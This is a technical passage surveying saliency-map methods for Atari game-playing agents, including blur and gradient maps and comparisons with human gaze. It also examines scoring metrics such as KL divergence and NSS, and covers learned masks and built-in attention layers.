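LIME divides the image into superpixels instead of using a fixed mask, but these can also be too large. With the default of 50 superpixels that Agarwal and Nguyen used, the average superpixel in an 84 by 84 frame would contain 141 pixels, about as many as the 144 in a cell of the stretched 7 by 7 map. Superpixel borders follow the edges in the image, so their shapes usually fit the objects better than the map's cells do.

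Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, tried LIME on agents for Super Mario Bros, Enduro and Seaquest. They concluded that its superpixels were too large to capture specific regions. RISE was even less specific, because its maps included almost every pixel.

### When two cues can replace each other

Even a finer blur can miss what the agent relies on when the network has two sources for the same information. Suppose a logit is 1 if the agent detects the ball or a shadow that always accompanies it, and 0 if it detects neither. Blurring either one leaves the other visible, so the logit doesn't change and both score zero, although the agent depends entirely on having one of them.

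| | Either cue is enough | Both cues are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Both visible | 1 | 1 |
| One blurred | 1 | 0 |
| Both blurred | 0 | 0 |

If both cues are necessary, blurring either one has the full effect, so both score high. The two agents in the table rely on the same two objects, but one map is dark at both and the other is bright at both. A network can learn the first rule, where either cue is enough, with a single ReLU unit by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are each 1 when the cue is visible.

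Gradients also fail here because, when both cues are visible, a small change in either one leaves the ReLU at zero. The gradient is therefore zero for both cues, and this part of the network contributes nothing to a Grad-CAM map. A plain activation map would show both cues if they activate the layer strongly enough, so in this case it is more useful than a method that measures dependence.

Blurring two places at once would reveal the cues, but the 256 tested points form 32,640 pairs, so testing them all would take over 120 times as many passes. RISE can detect the cues with less computation because each of its masks hides several areas at once. If each cue is visible in half of the masks, independently of the other, the average output is 1 over the masks that show the ball, 1 over those that show the shadow, and 0.75 over those that show a given irrelevant area. Both cues therefore stand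 out, although it may take many masks to measure the difference reliably, and the map is still blurry.

Atari agents often have redundant cues because the game changes little from one frame to the next. In Pong, the LSTM's memory of the ball may be one such cue, so the ball's low score is hard to interpret.

The same doubt applies to Greydanus and colleagues' maps of weaker agents. In the racing game Enduro, the map marked the distant mountains instead of the car ahead that the agent should have avoided. In Frostbite, it marked the goal at the top of the screen instead of the platform on which the agent was about to land. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that these agents were fixed on distractions. This reading is more convincing than in Pong because these agents did play badly, but the unmarked area around the car could still mean that the agent already had the car's position from earlier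 frames.

Zuo and colleagues, like Puri and colleagues, object that testing one place at a time misses the joint effect of several features. They checked whether an agent would choose the same action when it received only the parts of the frame that the map marked, with the rest replaced by background. With Greydanus and colleagues' maps, the agent chose the same action in 16.9% of frames in Super Mario Bros, 46.1% in Ms. Pac-Man and 92.7% in a simulation of motorway driving. Zuo and colleagues' own method trains a second network to produce maps that pass this kind of test, and with those maps the figures were 95.9%, 98.7% and 98.1%.

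The low figures fit their explanation but don't prove it. The test fades each pixel towards the background according to its value on the map, so a map with one very bright spot and many moderate ones hides most of the frame, even if it ranks every region correctly. The wide variation between games also suggests the joint effects matter much more in some than in others.

### Networks that don't shrink the image

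Researchers have to choose between a fine early map and an informative late one because the network shrinks the image as it processes it. A network with a stride of 1 and suitable zero padding in every layer keeps an 84 by 84 frame at 84 by 84 throughout. If its filters also have an odd width, each cell's receptive field is centred exactly on the corresponding pixel, so the map lines up with the frame without being stretched.

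Keeping the full input resolution up to the last layer would make the DQN network much larger. The last feature map would have 84 × 84 × 64 = 451,584 numbers instead of 3,136, and the fully connected layer would need about 231 million weights instead of 1.6 million. Full resolution is more practical for small inputs such as a chess board, where a network can easily keep one cell for each of the 64 squares. Dubost and colleagues shrink the image and then restore it. Pham and Cangelosi use windows that don't overlap in the part of the network that produces the map, which makes the displacement in their formula zero.

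Receptive fields grow with depth even when a feature map keeps one cell for every square of a chess board. Each layer of 3 by 3 filters extends the receptive field by one cell on every side, so after seven layers the cell for one corner can depend on a piece in the opposite corner. A bright cell may therefore be responding to a piece elsewhere on the board.

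## How two maps are compared

Heat maps of the same frame can mark the same objects at very different resolutions, so a score that compares them depends on resolution as well as on what the agent does. This affects comparisons of activation maps with blur maps, and of an agent's map with a record of where people looked. The most complete figures for Atari agents come from comparisons with human gaze, which use scoring methods from research on predicting where people look in photographs.

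### The gaze recordings

*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) provides the gaze recordings that Saran and Short later used, covering 117 hours of play in 20 games. The game paused at every frame so that each frame could be matched with the player's gaze and action. At the full speed of 60 frames a second, people react too late for the three to match. In one Breakout example, the player made the right move 17 frames after it was needed.

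Some frames took much longer to view than others. One simple Frostbite frame took a single fixation (a moment when the eye rests on one point) and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took a series of eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds. The eye tracker's average error was 0.4 degrees of the player's field of view, on a screen 44.6 degrees wide.

Agents make mistakes that good players don't, so they reach frames with no recorded human gaze. Guo and colleagues therefore compare their agents with a network that predicts human gaze, and Saran and Short do the same. The "human" map in these comparisons is thus an approximation. When Guo and colleagues tested their network on recordings that weren't in its training data, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the real gaze and a KL divergence of 1.41.

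### From gaze points to a score

A gaze recording is a list of points and an agent's map is a grid, so researchers have to process both before comparing them, starting by making them the same size. Nikulin and colleagues stretch their agents' maps to the full screen of 160 by 210 pixels. Each input to their network covers eight frames of the game, so they pool the gaze points from all eight. A highlight that the stretching puts in the wrong place counts as a miss.

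The next step is to blur the gaze points into a smooth map. The width of the blur affects the agent's score. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, explain that the blur is usually a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle. That is roughly the size of the fovea, the part of the retina that sees fine detail, and it also allows for tracker error. Nikulin and colleagues instead use 5 pixels, which on their screen is about 1.4 degrees horizontally and 0.7 degrees vertically.

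For KL divergence, each map must also add up to 1. The simplest way is to divide every cell by the total, but Saran and Short use a softmax in their training loss, which gives different shares. If a map has four cells with values of 3, 1, 0 and 0, division gives 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, while softmax gives 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. Softmax leaves no cell at exactly zero, where the logarithm would be undefined.

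A zero in the agent's map where a person looked would make the divergence infinite, so researchers add a small constant. Guo and colleagues use 2.2204 × 10⁻¹⁶, as do Saran and Short. If a person looked only at the third of the four cells, the divergence with this constant is 36.0 when the shares come from division and 3.2 when they come from softmax.

The size of the constant also affects the divergence. A cell that holds a tenth of the gaze and is exactly zero on the agent's map adds 3.4. The same cell would add 2.1 with a constant of 10⁻¹⁰, which Zhang and colleagues used to train their gaze predictor. KL figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the constants match or the maps contain no zeros.

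### What each score punishes

Swapping the two maps doesn't change their Pearson correlation, so missed regions and extra regions lower it equally. For the same reason, you can't tell from a low correlation which kind of error the map has.

KL divergence depends on which map is the reference. The divergence from gaze to map uses the gaze map as the reference, so a dark cell where the person looked is very expensive, while a bright cell elsewhere costs only the share it takes from the right places. The divergence from map to gaze uses the agent's map as the reference, and it punishes brightness where nobody looked. (The letters can mislead here. Guo and colleagues call the human map *Q* and Saran and Short call it *P*, but both compute the divergence from gaze to map.)

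Normalised scanpath saliency, or NSS, uses the gaze points without turning them into a map. It subtracts the average of the agent's map from every cell, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the results at the points where people looked. A score of 1 means those points were, on average, one standard deviation brighter than the map's average, and a score of 0 is what chance would give. Bright regions where nobody looked lower the score because they make the places where people looked stand out less.

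Shuffled AUC compares a point where someone looked in this frame with a point where someone looked in another frame, and measures how often the map is brighter at the first. A map that never changes scores 0.5, even if it always marks the part of the screen where people look most. Shuffled AUC uses only the order of brightness. If a blur map gives two regions values of 9 and 1, taking square roots changes their shares from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, which changes the KL divergence but not the shuffled AUC.

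Which map is best can depend entirely on the score used. Bylinskii and colleagues tested several simple maps as predictions of where 39 people looked in 300 photographs. Higher scores are better except for KL divergence, which is calculated from gaze to map and is better when lower.

| Map used as the prediction | Correlation | KL | NSS | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One viewer's gaze | 0.53 | 6.19 | 1.65 | 0.64 |
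| A bright centre | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Gaze from another photograph | 0.20 | 6.12 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Chance | 0.00 | 2.09 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

One person's gaze is the best prediction by three of the scores. It is the worst by KL because it leaves most of the photograph at zero. The chance map does better on KL because it gives every pixel some brightness.

Correlation and KL divergence also disagree in Atari games. Zhang and colleagues compared human gaze with maps of movement between frames, and with maps from an older method that marks contrasts in features such as brightness and orientation. Averaged over the 20 games, the correlation with gaze was 0.14 for movement and about −0.01 for the older method. But the older method did much better on KL, where lower is better, scoring 4.4 against 11.1 for movement. A movement map is zero wherever nothing moves, but people often look at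 things that are standing still, and KL penalizes those misses heavily.

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, show that such disagreements would remain even with perfect knowledge of where people look. They invented a distribution of gaze points, so that the true distribution was known, and derived the best map for each score. For NSS the best map is the distribution itself. For correlation and KL it is the distribution blurred with the same Gaussian used to blur the gaze points, though for correlation this is a close approximation. For shuffled AUC it is the distribution divided by where people look in general. When they tested the maps on 1,000 simulated sets of gaze points, no single map was best on every score.

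So a researcher can improve a map's KL divergence or correlation by choosing a better blur, without learning anything more about the agent.

### One cell in sixteen

A 4 by 4 grid shows how resolution affects these scores. Suppose the person looks at a single cell. A fine map puts 0.9 of its brightness in that cell and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 15. A coarse map, which can only show 2 by 2 blocks, spreads 0.9 over the block containing that cell, or 0.225 per cell, and 0.1 over the other 12 cells.

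All the gaze is in one cell, so the KL divergence from gaze to map is ln(1/p), where p is the map's value in that cell. This is ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 for the fine map and ln(1/0.225) = 1.49 for the coarse map. The difference is ln 4, because the coarse map spreads the same brightness over four times as many cells. The last column shows a map that is as sharp as the fine one but marks an adjacent cell.

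| | Fine map | Coarse map | Fine map, one cell off |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from gaze to map | 0.11 | 1.49 | 5.01 |
| KL from map to gaze | 3.0 | 26.1 | 35.2 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| NSS | 3.87 | 1.73 | −0.26 |

(The second row depends almost entirely on the small constant, here 2.2204 × 10⁻¹⁶, because the gaze map is zero in 15 of the 16 cells.)

The coarse map gets the same scores whichever cell of the block the person looked at. If a ball moves to another cell of the block and the person's eyes follow it, neither the coarse map nor its scores change. The fine map has to move with the ball to keep its advantage. A fine map that picked one of the four cells at random would average 3.78 on KL, much worse than the coarse map's 1.49.

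A map therefore gets a better KL score if it is spread out when the position is uncertain. That is reasonable for a prediction of human gaze. But an activation map can be spread out even when the agent represents the ball's position precisely, since the channels may encode where the ball is within a cell. The score doesn't distinguish this from uncertainty in the agent.

### How much a 7 by 7 grid costs

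On an 84 by 84 frame, a fixation blurred by one degree is a spot with a standard deviation of about 1.9 pixels horizontally and 2.9 vertically. The best activation map that a 7 by 7 grid allows, with each cell drawn as a 12-pixel square, still has a KL divergence of about 0.6 when the fixation is in the middle of a square and about 1.8 when it is where four squares meet. The score therefore changes by more than 1 as a ball crosses the grid, even if the agent's use of the ball stays the same.

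A blur map has a smaller handicap. If the logits change in proportion to the brightness the blur removes, a tiny ball appears as a spot with a standard deviation of about 3.5 pixels, and the divergence is about 0.3. Geometry alone therefore gives the blur map an advantage of between 0.3 and 1.5.

Summing both maps and the gaze map within the cells of the coarsest one before scoring removes most of this advantage. In the 4 by 4 example, the correct fine map then scores 0.08 and the coarse one 0.11. This comparison shows whether the maps agree about the region, while the full-resolution comparison shows how much detail the coarse map loses. A study that reports only the full-resolution score doesn't separate the two.

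Real agents don't always show the expected advantage. Nikulin and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, both with an added layer that produces a map. One kind shrinks the image much more than the other. They ran both on recorded human play and compared the maps with the players' gaze points. The table gives averages over five agents of each kind.

| | NSS, coarse | NSS, fine | Shuffled AUC, coarse | Shuffled AUC, fine |
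|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Enduro | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.62 | −0.14 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Seaquest | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Space Invaders | 1.57 | −0.23 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The fine maps scored better than the coarse maps in three games on NSS and in four on shuffled AUC. In every game, the version that scored better on NSS also scored better on KL. The fine maps have a negative average NSS in two games, although Nikulin and colleagues say that all their models did better than random. The results for the fine maps also varied widely between training runs. A fine map can highlight a small area in the wrong place, and it then scores worse than a coarse map would.

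### The coverage score

Saran and Short wanted a score that punishes an agent for missing what a person looked at, but not for responding to other things as well. They chose the KL divergence from gaze to map, which they also use in their gaze loss, and call it the coverage score:

coverage = Σ *g* × log( (*g* + ε) / (*m* + ε) )

where *g* is a cell of the gaze map, *m* is the same cell of the agent's map and ε is the small constant. Lower is better. Extra regions still cost something, as they do in the gaze loss. If the person looks at one cell and the map spreads its brightness evenly over *k* cells including that one, the score is ln *k*, which is 1.4 for four cells and 2.8 for sixteen. Missing the cell altogether costs 36.

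They applied it to agents trained with PPO, an algorithm for learning a policy, in six games. For each game, they took 100 frames from the agent's play, compared the blur map and predicted gaze map for each frame, and averaged the scores. They also scored each game's gaze maps against the blur maps of the agents for the other five games.

| Map from | Asterix gaze | Breakout gaze | Centipede gaze | Ms. Pac-Man gaze | Phoenix gaze | Seaquest gaze |
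|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix agent | **1.72** | 5.26 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 5.07 |
| Breakout agent | 6.97 | **2.09** | 6.40 | 6.46 | 10.75 | 7.70 |
| Centipede agent | 4.64 | 4.94 | **1.86** | 5.49 | 5.19 | 5.97 |
| Ms. Pac-Man agent | 3.13 | 3.80 | 3.34 | **1.78** | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Phoenix agent | 14.61 | 11.13 | 9.86 | 13.34 | **3.55** | 14.10 |
| Seaquest agent | 6.34 | 5.57 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.49 | **3.03** |

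The same-game scores run from 1.72 to 3.55, and each is the lowest in its row and in its column. The Phoenix column provides almost no evidence of a match, though, because the gaze scores 3.55 against the Phoenix agent's map and 3.59 against the map of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, which has a different screen.

Part of the reason is that some agents' maps score well or badly regardless of which game's gaze they are compared with. The Ms. Pac-Man agent's maps average 3.5 against the other games' gaze, while the Phoenix agent's maps average 12.6, probably because the Phoenix maps are close to zero over much of the screen and the Ms. Pac-Man maps are more spread out. Comparing scores within a row avoids this problem because they all use the same agent's maps. The Phoenix maps score 3.55 against Phoenix gaze and at least 9.86 against any other, so they fit their own game much better.

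Saran and Short treat a comparison with other games' maps as equivalent to one with random maps, but the other games' maps are probably easier to beat. The screen covers 1,271 square degrees. By the usual formula for a Gaussian, a flat map scores about 4.3 against a single fixation blurred by one degree, and less if the gaze is more spread out. Of the 30 scores between different games, 24 are above 4.3, so most of these maps probably fit the gaze worse than a flat map would. All six same-game scores are below 4.3.

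But the table can't show whether an agent responds to the right object at the right moment. In Breakout the paddle is always at the bottom of the screen, so a map that was always bright there might also fit Breakout gaze better than Asterix gaze. A fairer test would compare each map with gaze from other frames of the same game, much as shuffled AUC does.

The table also covers blur maps of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Saran and Short used the same formula in a loss on the activation maps of agents trained by imitation. The table doesn't show that activation maps resemble human gaze, so the evidence for the loss has to come from their results with it.

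### How training changes the match

Guo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained 540 PPO agents with different random seeds and discount factors on six games (Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest). They made blur maps at every fifth pixel and compared them with predicted gaze on 100 frames per game, using correlation and the KL divergence from gaze to map.

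The researchers first checked that the maps were stable. Maps from agents trained identically except for the random seed had an average correlation of 0.92, so they averaged the maps of five agents.

The correlation with human gaze rose from 0.17 before any training to 0.32 at the end, so only the increase of 0.15 can come from training. An untrained network already responds to conspicuous shapes, and people may look at some of the same shapes.

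Guo and colleagues also compared the agents' maps with two controls, maps of movement and maps of low-level visual contrast. After training, the agents' maps resembled human gaze more than either control. They then measured how closely each similarity tracked the agent's game score during training.

| Agent's map compared with | Link between likeness and game score, with likeness measured by correlation | With likeness measured by KL |
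|---|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Movement | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Low-level contrast | −0.26 | −0.69 |

Each game has only ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. The controls help address this, because likeness to movement could also have risen during training but followed the score less closely. In Breakout, however, the correlations for gaze (0.66) and movement (0.64) are almost the same. Montezuma's Revenge is excluded because the agents never scored. A shared rise during training can't explain another result from Guo and colleagues, who tested agents trained with six other algorithms, including DQN, and found an average correlation of 0.63 between game score and likeness to gaze in five games.

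The discount factor also changed the maps. Overall, they were most similar to human gaze at 0.9, rather than at the usual setting of 0.99. At 0.9999, a Breakout agent's map highlighted the number of lives left, which people rarely look at. In Seaquest, the agents trained at 0.9 scored 15% higher than the standard agents, and their maps highlighted an approaching enemy instead of the oxygen bar.

Guo and colleagues' most practical proposal is to use the comparison to diagnose failures. They collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze than usual, and they conclude that the agent had not attended to what mattered. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze, which suggests that the agent responded to the danger but chose the wrong move. This is a useful way to sort failures, but the match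 may also improve near a ghost because the frame has one obvious thing to respond to.

On late Breakout frames that the agents had never reached, the correlation with gaze fell significantly while KL hardly changed, so the result depends on which score is used. Guo and colleagues suggest that the maps still covered the ball and paddle, which would keep KL steady, and that unfamiliar arrangements of bricks lowered the correlation.

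### Likeness to gaze is not faithfulness

A map is faithful if it marks the regions that the agent's output depends on. Human gaze is evidence of what a person needed to see, but an agent may need something else. For example, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents that relied on hint pixels, which were dots at the top of the screen. A faithful map of such an agent would score poorly against human gaze because it would mark the dots, which a player has no reason to look at, while an unfaithful map that ignored the dots and marked the ball would score well.

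The gaze predictor's maps match recorded human gaze very well but contain no information about any agent. If similarity to human gaze measured faithfulness, these maps would be an excellent explanation of every agent, including one that acts at random.

Similarity to human gaze is not enough to choose between map methods. An activation map might match gaze better than a blur map because the network's activity follows conspicuous objects, whether or not the agent uses them. This problem affects the main results of Guo and colleagues less, because they keep the method fixed and compare agents. Within its limits, blurring directly measures how much the agent depends on a region, so if the maps become more or less like gaze during training, the agent has probably changed too. Guo and colleagues still advise treating the maps as a source of hypotheses to test by altering the game. Deletion tests,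 which remove the regions a map marks, need no human reference.

The more recent *CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that sees only one patch of the Atari screen at a time, so there is no doubt about where it looks. At each step, the agent uses the last four patches it saw to choose a move in the game and one of 25 positions for the next patch. Pauses and large eye movements reduce its reward.

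Lorenz and colleagues compared where the agent looked with where people looked in Asterix, H.E.R.O. and Seaquest. When they added all the looks into one map, the match was close early in the game and weaker later. But the agent looked at things in a very different order from people. In one Asterix scene, its character was in the top left corner while it kept looking at an empty area on the right, and it regularly missed approaching enemies. In Seaquest it scored 20 points without pausing, compared with 156 for non-expert players.

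They conclude that saliency maps alone are "an insufficient metric" for this kind of behaviour. A map that adds up the agent's looks over an episode does not record their order, and in a fast game the order can decide whether the agent sees an enemy in time.

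## Getting fine maps without the cost

A perturbation map takes hundreds of passes because the method computes each frame's map from scratch. Researchers can avoid this by doing the heavy computation once, during training, or by building an agent that produces a fine map as part of choosing its action. Several methods produce a sharp map in about the time of a single pass, but each has a drawback.

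| Approach | Work for each new map | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the agent so that its gradients are readable | one backward pass | the map explains a new agent |
| Train a second network to draw the map | one pass through that network | the map may reflect the second network |
| Build an attention layer into the agent | none | the agent needs a new design and new training |
| Test channels instead of patches of the image | one pass per channel | the grid stays coarse |

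### Retraining the agent

A gradient map has a value for every pixel and takes one backward pass, but it is often too noisy to read. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2022) introduces DIGR, a method that trains a new agent whose gradient maps resemble the old agent's blur maps.

They start with an agent trained in the usual way and make blur maps for a sample of its frames. They used 1,000 frames from a small grid world, 10,000 from Breakout and 2,500 from the driving simulator CARLA. A new network with random weights then learns from two losses. One is policy distillation, which penalizes the new agent when its action probabilities differ from the old agent's. The other penalizes gradients in the places where the old agent's blur map is dark:

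loss = (1/*N*) Σ [blur map ≤ 0.1] × gradient map + α × KL(old policy, new policy)

*N* is the number of values in the map, and the bracket is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Both maps are scaled so that the brightest value is 1.

Suppose a frame has four pixels, with blur values of 1, 0.5, 0.05 and 0 and gradient values of 1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Only the last two pixels count, so the gradient penalty is (0.6 + 0.4)/4 = 0.25. To lower it, the network has to reduce the last two gradients relative to the first, because rescaling would undo an equal reduction in all of them. But the second pixel's gradient could drop to 0 without raising the penalty, so the new maps can leave out things that the blur map marks.

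On the same graphics card, a blur map took 0.97 seconds and a gradient map 0.0021 seconds. A CARLA frame arrives every 0.05 seconds, so the car receives another 19 frames before a blur map is ready. DIGR still needs blur maps for training, but at 0.97 seconds each, the 2,500 for CARLA take only about 40 minutes.

Xing and colleagues checked the maps on 10,000 frames from the grid world, where a red agent has to pick up a green object. They assumed that the agent and the green object matter and that empty tiles don't, and left out the walls and the other objects because their importance is uncertain.

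| Map | Brightness on agent and target | Brightness on empty tiles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, retrained agent | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.997 |
| Gradient, original agent | 56.0 | 278.1 | 0.840 |
| Guided backpropagation, original agent | 82.8 | 35.7 | 0.993 |
| Blur, original agent | 86.1 | 77.8 | 0.989 |
| SARFA, original agent | 58.4 | 42.2 | 0.895 |
| Grad-CAM, original agent | 43.1 | 365.0 | 0.686 |

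The retrained agent's maps are the cleanest, as expected, because its loss penalizes gradients on tiles where the blur map is dark. But guided backpropagation, the best of the low-compute methods, scores almost as well on the original agent, so DIGR had little room to improve on it, at least in this task.

The gradient map can also miss pixels that affect the agent's choice. It adds up the gradients of all the action probabilities, each weighted by its probability. Suppose an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and brightening a certain pixel moves probability from the second action to the first. The two gradients have equal weights and opposite signs, so they cancel and the pixel is dark on the map, even though it could determine which action the agent prefers. A blur map based on KL divergence would register the change.

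Xing and colleagues plot the new agents' returns (total reward per episode) beside those of the originals and call them similar, but give no number for the difference. The original Breakout agent averaged 320 points.

Similar returns don't make the retrained agent the same as the original. Two networks can choose the same actions in familiar frames for different reasons, and the results include evidence that these two respond differently. Xing and colleagues tried four kinds of adversarial attack, which make small changes to the input to mislead the network. The retrained agents withstood all four much better than the originals. Distillation alone helped only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the gradient penalty. The improvement benefits anyone who plans to use the new agent, but because the two agents react differently to the same pixels, a map of the new one is weak evidence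 of why the old one crashed the car.

### Training a second network to draw the map

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent unchanged and train a second network to produce a mask, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. They multiply the frame by the mask, so that pixels near 0 turn black, and give the result to the agent. The mask network learns from this loss:

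loss = ½ Σ (output for masked frame − output for original frame)² + α × Σ mask

The first term keeps the agent's behaviour the same and the second keeps the mask small. The training data are 50,000 frames from the agent's own play and need no manual labels. The mask network reuses the agent's convolutional layers, with their weights frozen, and learns only the layers that turn the coarse feature map into a full-size mask.

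Since masking turns pixels black, it can't hide an object that is already black. In Tennis some relevant features are black, so Shi and colleagues brighten every pixel slightly before applying the mask.

Shi and colleagues trained a driving agent on one map of the Duckietown simulator and tested it on ten, with and without the mask. The agent earned more reward with the mask on nine of the ten maps. They conclude that the mask keeps what is relevant to the task and filters out the rest.

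That may be true, but it makes the mask a less convincing explanation of the original agent. Hiding the background can raise the agent's return only if the background was affecting its driving, and a faithful map would show that effect. Some of the differences in return may be noise, since each average covers only 15 episodes. The masks sometimes marked distractions. On two maps, the agent got stuck at a corner between grass and a lake, and there the mask moved from the white edge line to the grass and water.

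Shi and colleagues also trained new agents that could see only the pixels a given method had marked. The table shows average returns over five training runs.

| Pixels chosen by | Enduro | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 2,755 | 2,357 | 740 |
| Blur map | 1,741 | 1,830 | 563 |
| Gradient map | 820 | 836 | 298 |

This is good evidence that the learned masks keep the information needed to play well. But a new agent can learn to use information that the old one ignored, so the test is only weak evidence about the old agent.

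Another experiment has a similar problem. Shi and colleagues varied α to get masks of different sizes, scored how well each mask covered the lane markings and removed the background, and compared the scores with the masked agent's return. The product of the two scores was clearly related to return on four Duckietown maps, with *R*² between 0.50 and 0.76. They changed only the mask and kept the agent the same, so they measured how the masked agent's performance depends on which parts of the image it sees. They present this, however, as a study of how the agent's attention influences its performance.

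### One mask for each action

VisionMask, the method of Zuo and colleagues, uses a completely separate network that draws one mask for each possible action. Its loss asks for four things:

- The agent should still choose the same action when it sees only what the mask keeps.
- When it sees only what the mask leaves out, its action probabilities should be as equal as possible.
- The masks should be small.
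- Neighbouring pixels should have similar values.

The second requirement helps with cues that can replace each other, such as the ball and its shadow. The loss of Shi and colleagues is lowest when the mask keeps only one of them. VisionMask's loss favors keeping both, because dropping one would leave a usable cue in the rest of the image.

But an agent that has lost its information won't necessarily become undecided. A Super Mario agent might run right whenever it sees nothing of interest, since that is usually the way forward. The loss would then favour a leftover image that makes the agent undecided, even if it still contains useful information.

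The first version of the paper claims a 14.9% higher insertion score and a 30.08% higher F1 than other methods. F1 is based on how often the agent chooses the same action when it sees the masked frame, averaged so that rare actions count as much as common ones. Without this averaging, an agent could score well by matching only its common actions. In Super Mario Bros, LIME's masks kept the action the same in 78.7% of frames, but their F1 was only 0.23.

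Averages over the four games in that version put the claims in perspective.

| | F1 | Insertion score, whole image |
|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| RISE | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Average of all four rival methods | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The claimed percentages seem to be differences in percentage points, and they compare VisionMask with the average of the other methods, some of which are very weak. The gain over RISE, the best of them, is about 22 points on F1 and 7 on insertion. It almost disappears in Enduro, where the agent takes the same action in 90.6% of frames with VisionMask and 90.3% with RISE. Zuo and colleagues write that VisionMask outperforms every other method in every environment, but SARFA has the better deletion score in Enduro and, over the whole image, in Ms. Pac-Man. A later version of the paper, which covers six environments and compares VisionMask with five other methods,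 no longer makes either claim and shows RISE doing better on deletion in Super Mario Bros.

The same-action test also favours VisionMask because it is close to what VisionMask's loss trains for and fills the hidden areas the same way as in training. The other methods had no such training.

### Whose explanation is a learned mask?

A mask network receives the whole frame, so it can learn to predict the agent's action and then leave visible whatever produces that action. Suppose a Breakout agent moves left because the ball is on the left, but would also move left if only a certain brick were visible. The mask network could hide the ball and keep the brick. The map would then be wrong, even though the agent's action was the same and the mask was small. The size and smoothness penalties discourage elaborate patterns but don't prevent the network from selecting the wrong small region.

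Reusing the agent's convolutional layers, as Shi and colleagues do, bases the mask on features the agent has. It doesn't show which of those features the agent uses, because the new layers have their own weights. VisionMask depends even less on the agent. Once trained, the only information it uses about the agent is which action the agent chose. If someone then altered the agent, VisionMask would still produce the same mask for each action until someone retrained it.

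It therefore makes sense to treat a learned mask as a prediction about the agent and check it by changing the frame. In Super Mario Bros, the mask marked two piranha plants when the agent moved left. When Zuo and colleagues removed the plants, the agent jumped right instead. In Seaquest, removing a marked shark made the agent stop firing. These are good checks because they directly test how the agent behaves, though a few chosen examples can't show how often the masks are right.

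### Building the map into the agent

An attention layer inside the agent avoids the problem of a separate explainer, because the agent itself uses the layer to make its decisions. Nikulin and colleagues put such a layer, called Free Lunch Saliency, between the last convolutional layer and the fully connected one. It computes one positive number for each cell of the feature map and multiplies all the cell's channels by it. These numbers form the saliency map. To display it, the researchers draw each number over its cell's whole receptive field, which aligns the map with the frame but blurs it.

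This map is better evidence of what the agent uses than a plain activation map, since a cell with a weight near zero passes almost nothing to later layers. But the weight alone doesn't measure a cell's importance, because it is multiplied by the cell's activation. A cell with a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 50 passes on 5, which is more than the 2 passed on by a cell with a weight of 1 and an activation of 2.

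Nikulin and colleagues compared a coarse version, which keeps DQN's convolutional layers, with a fine version whose layers shrink the image much less. They trained five agents of each kind on each game.

| Average score | No attention | Coarse | Coarse, summed | Fine, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
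| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

The coarse version plays about as well as the network without attention. Its lead in Space Invaders means little because it has a standard deviation of 13,230. The fine version produces sharp maps but scores lower than the coarse one in every game, which Nikulin and colleagues present as a trade-off between map quality and playing performance.

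But the fine network also adds up each channel over the whole screen before the fully connected layer, because its last feature map is so large that the network would not otherwise fit into the graphics card's memory. Nikulin and colleagues trained the coarse network with the same summing to test its effect, and the scores dropped sharply. The fine network does better than this version of the coarse network in four games out of six. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the summing, which discards much of the information about where things are, although BeamRider is a clear exception.

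They also tried putting the attention layer after the first convolutional layer, where the map is finer. The agents played as well as before, but the pictures were less coherent. With an attention layer after every convolution, the combined maps were very blurry.

Comparison with human gaze doesn't show which design is best. On NSS, the fine version scored highest in Breakout and the coarse one in Enduro, while two earlier attention designs split the other three games.

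### Summing without losing the position

Mott and colleagues' S3TA also sums over the screen but loses less information. As Nikulin and colleagues describe it, S3TA attaches fixed position codes to the feature map before summing, so the sums carry information about where the attended objects are. At every step, its LSTM generates queries from its memory, and four attention heads match these queries to places on the screen. S3TA plays the Atari games at a level comparable with the best agents of its time.

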